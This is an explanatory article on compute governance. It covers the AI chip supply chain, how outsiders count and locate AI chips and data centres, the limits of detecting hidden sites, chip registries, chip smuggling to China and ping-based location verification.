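# Overseeing AI through data-centre computing capacity: what monitoring and access control can verify

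## Why are AI chips and data centres proposed as a point of oversight?

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months in large industrial buildings, so a government that wants to know who is building such systems, or to stop someone from building them, can start with the processors. The United States has already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the US, Britain and the EU all pay for computing capacity that researchers can use. Researchers have also proposed much broader measures, including an international register of chips and a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. Most of these schemes require an overseer to establish facts about machines it doesn't own.

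### Terms

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, just as litres measure the size of a tank and litres per minute measure the flow from a tap.

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI work in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Large AI systems need thousands of chips, which operators join with very fast links into a cluster that works as a single machine. A data centre consists of this hardware and everything that keeps it running, such as the power supply, cooling, network connections, backup generators and guards. One data centre can hold several clusters. *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the industry (Pilz and Heim, 2023),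 notes that an AI cluster is hard for an inspector to tell from an ordinary one without knowing which chips are inside, because both kinds sit in similar servers in similar buildings.

Training is the process by which an AI model learns from large amounts of data, and a training run is one complete instance of it. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A workload is any job run on the chips, whether training, inference or something unrelated to AI. A compute provider is a company that owns or operates AI chips and rents them out, usually over the internet. The biggest outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

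Proposals that rely on evidence from the chip itself use two more terms. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The signature lets a distant party check that the statement came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way.

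### The argument from the hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Its contributors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a range of universities and institutes. The paper starts from the observation that AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, plus skilled people to combine them. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can easily copy, so access to them is hard to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and only one user at a time can occupy a given amount of their capacity.

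The argument for controlling compute also depends on compute being important to AI progress. Sastry and colleagues note that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, mostly because developers bought more chips, and that the extra compute had reliably produced better models. Whether the same capabilities will keep needing as much compute is a separate question. Sastry and colleagues then name four properties that make compute governable.

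Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. By one estimate, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a facility for such machines needs permits, a large grid connection and sometimes several billion dollars. The source of this estimate acknowledges that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, at a cost, and that most large data centres house general-purpose hardware, so finding one does not show that it is used for AI.

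Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. No one can cut off access to a published research paper in this way. A government that doesn't hold the chips can use this control only if it can get the holder to act.

The third property is quantifiability. The paper states that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." This is reasonable for hardware, because a chip has a rated speed, a memory size and a rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, and an inspector can count chips but not talent. The claim is less well supported for the total compute that went into a particular model. That number depends on what the operator did with the machine over several weeks, and the paper notes that methods for measuring it lack a full standard.

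The last is supply chain concentration: very few companies can make the chips, or the machines and parts that go into them.

Sastry and colleagues expect regulation of how people use finished models as well as of hardware, but think rules on use alone would be insufficient for the gravest risks. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, and once thieves steal the model or its makers publish it, no regulator will find every copy. Training the model takes a concentration of hardware that is much easier to detect. Oversight through compute therefore works poorly against small deployments and against specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute to train.

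### The supply chain in 2026

The concentration described in 2024 has mostly held, although the tightest bottleneck has shifted. The first bottleneck is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, a technology that the Dutch manufacturer ASML describes in *Our products* as "unique to ASML". ASML warned in October that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026).

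Most of the advanced machines' output comes from one company's factories. The Taiwanese firm TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at 5 and 3 nanometres, the labels for the two generations of chipmaking that matter most here, according to *AI Chip Components*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI. TSMC is nearly the only supplier at 3 nanometres, though TrendForce describes this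 as temporary in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so shares have shifted quickly among the same three firms.

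Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a shared layer of silicon. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded its lines, memory became the scarcer part, and Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), expects it to stay scarce through 2027. But James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, describes the CoWoS lines as also sold out through 2027, and Intel as the only credible second source. Liu (2026), in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, has since reported confirmation that Google's TPU will use Intel's packaging technology. Packaging is the one link in the supply chain where concentration has visibly loosened, though the change from one company to two makes oversight only modestly harder.

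Some stages of the chip supply chain are more useful to monitor than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took only about 11% of leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and personal computers use the same production lines. Counting wafers at TSMC would therefore reveal little about AI chips. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, however, go almost entirely into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the same four companies took 80–85% of the output of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, and its *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts their share of CoWoS value in 2025 at over 90%.

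These estimates do not cover China's chip industry, because Epoch AI does not track the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Oversight that depends on TSMC, ASML and three memory makers becomes less effective as China makes more chips without them.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues separate three ways a government might use computing capacity to govern AI. The first is to see who has the capacity to build advanced AI. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government any training run above 10^26 operations, and the location and computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. These figures are compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a rule applies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international chip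 registry and ways of monitoring workloads without exposing their contents.

A government can also influence who gets computing capacity, for example by providing it to academics through public programmes or restricting it through export controls.

Enforcement is the most demanding use. The paper's examples include physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, remote restrictions built into the hardware, and a requirement that several parties consent before a large training run can start. The authors call these ideas exploratory and disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. They worry about threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power in whoever held the controls. One safeguard they suggest is excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from such controls.

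Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would push enforcement much further. Their nonprofit regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course of AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. Control of specialised chips is central to the plan, but their open research questions include how governments could use such controls to sustain a long moratorium and how to ensure that known chips are not being used to violate it.

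The three uses require very different standards of proof. A ministry handing out computing grants needs only a rough idea of who has what computing capacity. Export officials need to trace particular shipments. A state that has stopped its own AI projects because a rival promised to do the same needs to be confident that the rival has no undisclosed large cluster.

### From operations to chips and days

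A threshold in FLOP can seem abstract, but simple arithmetic turns it into machines and time. Take a training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the speed of an H100 in typical training work. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed, a fraction known as utilisation. The duration is

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

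The 10,000 chips have a combined top speed of 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so 10^25 FLOP would take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Using more chips shortens a training run. The same run would take 289 days on 1,000 chips and less than three days on 100,000. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore work out the most training its operator could have done since a given date, which is the main reason to count chips. The count gives only an upper limit. An outsider has to guess the utilisation, and on 10,000 chips the run takes 39 days at 30% utilisation but 23 days at 50%. The count also doesn't show whether the operator spent the month training a model or answering chatbot queries.

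### Four questions for a verifier

In discussions of verification, the prover is the party that operates the chips and must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A verifier may want to know how many chips exist, where they are, who uses them and what they compute. These are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

Even with perfect production records from TSMC and the memory makers, a verifier would know only how many chips left the factories in total. The chips then go to server makers, distributors and buyers, some of whom resell them, so the verifier could not tell from those records how many chips any one country or company has.

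Even if a verifier knows the street address of every chip, the building, the chips and the workload can belong to three different parties. The address may belong to a firm that supplies only the building and power, while other companies install their own hardware there, an arrangement Pilz and Heim describe as colocation. The hardware's owner may then rent it out online to a customer on another continent, which is why export rules written for shipments are hard to apply to remote use.

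Verifying a customer's identity does not show what the customer is using the chips for. A well-known AI company might rent 10,000 chips to train a new model, to serve an old one to the public, or to do some of each, and its identity documents would be the same in every case. To tell these uses apart, a verifier needs evidence from the chips, the network around them or the company's own records, and customers have the most reason to keep this evidence private.

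Success on the last question also does not make up for failure on the first. A verifier could hold a complete and accurate record of everything one 10,000-chip cluster computed in a month. But if the same operator had a second cluster of that size at an undeclared site, it could have done the 29-day run there, and the record would not show it.

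## How much of the world's AI computing capacity can be found and counted?

Outsiders can trace roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity to an owner, and a little under half to a building. Most of the public evidence for both figures comes from Epoch AI, which uses company accounts, building permits and satellite images. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they don't publish it.

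AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would be misleading, so Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the calculation uses data-sheet figures, two stocks of chips with the same total can perform differently on real work.

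### From sales to owners

Buyers rarely disclose how many AI chips they have bought, so the count starts with the sellers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each company has sold from reported revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and media reports. The total was about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were in use by then, about 16 million if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if it takes six.

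Dividing the total among owners takes more guesswork. Nvidia, which made most of these chips, has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data splits that half among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the split against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during a rapid AI build-out. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%.

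Some owners reveal enough for a tighter estimate. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase works out to 1,472 watts per added chip, close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 with its share of the server and other equipment. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which Epoch AI converted into an estimated number of chips. At typical rental prices, that many chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

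Epoch AI calculates that five big American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies had just over 5% (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of who owns roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips. These owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies and many national AI projects outside the United States.

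Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the same data to ask how much capacity could escape an international agreement on AI. They count 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips as traced to the companies that own them, though their total appears to be Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents rather than a count of physical chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI doesn't list individually, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. In their judgement, more work could trace all but roughly a million of these, but they show no calculation for that figure.

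The ownership data also has no breakdown by location, so a verifier cannot use it to find the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it because they rent nearly all the compute they use, and the data attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

### From owners to buildings

Epoch AI keeps a second database for AI data centres. According to the database's *Methodology*, the search for them begins with news reports, company announcements and social media posts. When the group read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings and matched them to an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana.

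Observers can tell a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of large cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner. But permits describe plans, which can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, although its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

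The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so an analyst can identify the type of cooling unit, measure its fans and calculate how much heat it can remove. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the satellite image shows seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

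Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The group now thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It compares several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

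The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. If nobody has disclosed which chips a building contains, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips it was buying about three months earlier, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs.

By Epoch AI's latest count, the database covers 99 sites and an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute as of 3 December 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, since both the located capacity and the world total are estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten give 15%, the same figure as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which was written when the database held only 13 sites, all in the United States. Coverage has since tripled, so the 15% doesn't show how much open research can find.

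The rest will be harder to find and count. Epoch AI says it could be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which may add up to a lot of compute. Some large buildings are also difficult to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips draw more power. Even a thorough analysis of a building may not reveal who is renting the chips inside.

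### Estimating a Chinese site from public evidence

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which American permit databases do not cover. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began with high-resolution images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because its buildings had few or no cooling towers, and modern AI servers produce more than ten times as much heat for their size as the industry average. Using the cooling model, they estimated a combined IT power capacity of 286 megawatts for the four remaining buildings, which had dense cooling and appeared finished.

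A finished building can still be empty, so Epoch AI looked for signs of activity at the Huawei Horinger site. One satellite image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Epoch AI's dated record of the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also mentions cars parked outside one building. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. For the fourth, a local government notice described a completion filing in September, and Epoch AI expects it to start up in December.

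Epoch AI then multiplied capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger area, to get an estimate of 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. This adjustment lowered the estimate by about a quarter, and it relied on a percentage that satellite images could not have shown.

Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales. Assuming a four-month lag between sale and use, they estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site holds roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. As a plausibility check, they noted that the site would have taken about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March.

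They compared this with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which belongs to SpaceX. At the time, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, which made Horinger about 7% as large. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 1.475 million, which would lower that figure to about 5.5%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but even the top of the interval for Horinger would be only about an eighth of the older figure for Colossus 2. Public evidence was therefore enough to establish that Colossus 2 is many times larger than Horinger, but it would not be enough to enforce a cap of, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents on a single site, because the interval for Horinger extends well above and below that number.

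### How small a site can outsiders find?

Horinger and Colossus 2 are enormous, and nobody was hiding them. An agreement to limit AI development would also have to deal with smaller, undeclared sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing or verifying such agreements. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at supervised facilities, bringing every new chip into a supervised facility, and finding existing chips outside supervision. For each task they look for a "breaking point", the facility size at which the proposed measures stop working. This size matters because AI developers may eventually need less compute for dangerous capabilities, and an agreement would then have to cover smaller facilities.

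They expect supervision of known facilities to keep working under a lower limit. Inspectors and instruments would monitor every chip, so lowering the limit would make supervision more expensive but not defeat it, and if monitoring failed the overseer could cut the power. They are similarly confident about new chips, because few factories can make them and governments could in the worst case halt production. Secret factories might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough to break the agreement, but those factories would still be easier to find than the data centres that used their chips.

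Nobody can switch off a building they haven't found, so that last resort is unavailable for hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first task to fail as facilities shrink. Their ranking is persuasive, yet two of the eight proposals contain none of the measures they list for this task. Their confidence about the other two tasks is easier to dispute, because they assume that governments have put the whole system in place and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. They also don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

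Their case rests largely on cooling. As a site gets smaller, its cooling equipment looks more like that of an ordinary building:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
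| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive |

Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite detection as dependable above about 10 megawatts and weak below. The direct test behind this figure is small. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open-source analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. They give no false-alarm rate, which would matter in a search across millions of buildings.

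The equivalence between 10 megawatts and 10,000 H100s also holds only for H100s. Cooling equipment indicates how much heat a data centre produces, but newer chips do more computing for the same heat. By Epoch AI's latest figures, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger. The limit of dependable detection is therefore close to the size of the 10,000-chip cluster that could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Smaller clusters are harder to detect but would take longer to complete the same run.

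Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have such loads too, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137 with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. A load of 1 megawatt could also come from a cold-storage warehouse or a large hospital. Getting power data requires the utility's cooperation, which a foreign verifier may not get. The data is most useful in combination with images, since a building that looks ordinary may still use electricity in an unusual way.

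Whistleblowers, interviews and sales records could reveal data centres that satellites can't identify from a building's appearance. A construction worker or technician, for example, could report one. But smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no measured success rate for any of these methods.

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say the subject is under-investigated and the uncertainty is large. The only upper limit they give for a hidden cluster is the total number of chips that might remain unaccounted for, about a million, which is ten times the size of the largest facility they consider.

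A data centre may host both AI and other work, which adds to the uncertainty. For this reason, Pilz and Heim did not try to separate AI sites from the rest when they estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye inferred AI use from the dense cooling and from Huawei documents about its servers, but accepted that the campus probably serves many kinds of customer.

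### What a mandatory registry would add

The methods described so far all infer computing capacity from the outside. A chip registry would replace much of that inference with records by requiring someone to report where each AI chip is and, in most versions, who owns it. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations. In the system they describe, an overseer tracks each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a supervised facility.

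Such records would be most useful for finding computing capacity that satellites are least able to detect. A container with 100 H100s has no visible signature, but its chips would still be in the registry. The registry would also identify the many owners who are currently unlisted, and inspectors could compare the number of chips recorded for a site with the number in its racks.

A chip registry would do less about chips already sold. Owners would have to declare those when the rules took effect, and anyone planning to break the rules would have a reason to leave some out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if new chips were tracked perfectly, a verifier would need to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, chips that predated the registry would fall to a third of the total after one year and a ninth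 after two. Even as a small share of the total, a million unregistered H100-equivalents would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

A registry entry also goes out of date when an owner moves or resells the chip without reporting it, because the entry still lists the chip's old location.

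## Can a chip's location be verified after it is sold?

A verifier can check remotely that an AI chip is still roughly where its owner says by timing how long the chip takes to answer a signal. This method is accurate to within hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China. It works only for chips that are switched on, connected to a network and running the right software. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign customers to use a monitoring tool. As of 8 December 2026, no US law required exporters to verify where their chips were, but Congress was considering a bill that would require it.

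### The evidence of smuggling

Location matters mainly because smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article, an October 2026 interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doesn't give the estimate's source, but Feldgoise mentions statistical models by researchers at Epoch AI and at CNAS, a Washington think tank. The top of Epoch AI's range for the same two years is about five times the bottom.

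Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled vary widely because the models start from detected smuggling. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers then have to guess what share of smuggling remains undetected, and Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether that share is 50% or 90%. If investigators knew of 50,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

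Some known smuggling cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report that a market vendor arranged a shipment to Shenzhen worth over $100 million. It also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

Feldgoise gives two reasons why AI chips are easy to divert. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad, so US law enforcement has little chance to intercept them. The chips also tend to change hands several times before reaching a user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

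The seller's invoices are also poor evidence of where a chip is. Caro (2026) notes in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia billed customers in Singapore $23.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, or 18% of its revenue, while less than 2% of its sales shipped there. At least $21 billion of goods therefore went elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is legal and common.

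Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling". It also states a belief that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Huang said the same of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US authorities are investigating for smuggling, and promised that Nvidia would cooperate with government inquiries. Even if Nvidia suspected none of its customers, a great deal of diversion could have happened further down the chain. The testimony doesn't give the number of smuggled chips, but Nvidia, which sells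 most of the world's AI chips, no longer disputes that smuggling happens.

### How a delay puts a limit on distance

Delay-based location verification, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a chip that can sign messages with a secret key stored inside it, and a "landmark" server that the verifier trusts and whose position is known. The check then runs as follows:

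1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a long random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the signed reply in advance. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so

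maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server if the signal travelled through fibre. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a very cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and set the limit at 1,500 km.

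The method is coarse because much of the delay has causes other than distance. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays the signal at each junction, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip in the same city as the server might take 10 milliseconds to reply, and that delay would establish only that it was within 1,000 km. These extra delays can only enlarge the circle, so a quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one shows very little. Adding servers in other places can narrow the possible area, since the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

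Whether a circle of 1,000 km is small enough depends on how far its centre is from China. A circle around Singapore is small enough, because even Hainan, China's large southern island, is almost 2,000 km away. But Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds. In countries that border China, a verifier therefore needs landmark servers close to the chips, with fast, direct connections to them.

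The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined the idea before CSET did. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged delay-based schemes the most promising. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but IAPS considered it much easier to fake, and export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in.

### What a reply does not show

A valid reply shows that the device holding a particular key was inside the circle at a particular moment. This conclusion fails if somebody has extracted the key or tampered with the software that handles the challenge. Each reply covers only one chip, so a verifier accounting for a cluster of 10,000 needs replies from all of them or from a random sample.

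Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's reply to a location check also doesn't identify the user. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could all pass a location check, which is why the US has begun to write separate rules for remote access.

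Delay-based checks also offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before a chip goes into service, according to a later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026). Smugglers can divert chips at this stage, when a crate may pass through several companies and the chips in it are switched off. To track chips in transit, US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

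A smuggled chip may never respond to a location check, so verification depends heavily on how the verifier treats missing responses. Legitimately owned chips also fail to respond when they break, lose power or are being repaired. If a regulator tracked a million exported chips and 1% missed a check for innocent reasons, it would have 10,000 missing responses to explain, and a few smuggled chips would be hard to pick out among them. The regulator could look for patterns, such as a whole shipment that never came online, but it would eventually need someone to inspect in person.

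### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges each method by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. This means that a regulator should be able to confirm the result, the result should be close enough to the truth to act on, the owner should find it hard to fake, and the regulator should be able to repeat the check later.

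The paper applies these criteria to five categories of method. Three are inspections, carried out in person, by mail or by video. The fourth is inventory management tools, and the fifth is geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, ping-based verification and "topology-based" methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods all fall short on security and that some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

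CSET compared physical inspections with ping-based verification by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, estimating in each one what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. CSET also expects ping-based verification to scale better, presumably because a server can challenge another thousand chips at little extra cost, while an inspector has to make another trip. The simulations give good grounds for preferring ping-based verification, but they are weaker evidence of how many smuggled chips either method would catch, because nobody knows how many there are or how smugglers would adapt.

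CSET therefore favours a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. A single body would know where each chip ought to be and report any that turned up elsewhere, even after several resales. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, or the chip designers, or trusted third parties. Centralising the job is meant to reduce non-compliance, since each new owner would otherwise have to report on itself. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers. At first, CSET would let each responsible company choose any method that met the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the best approach or keep the rules flexible.

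CSET is cautious about the overall value of such a system. It says location verification would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". But it also says the mechanisms have "significant shortcomings" that limit their effectiveness and net value, and that these shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise says the added costs could deter some smuggling, but exactly how much is unknowable. For a regulator, this means a location system could justify its cost through the investigations it starts, but could not by itself support a claim that smuggling had stopped.

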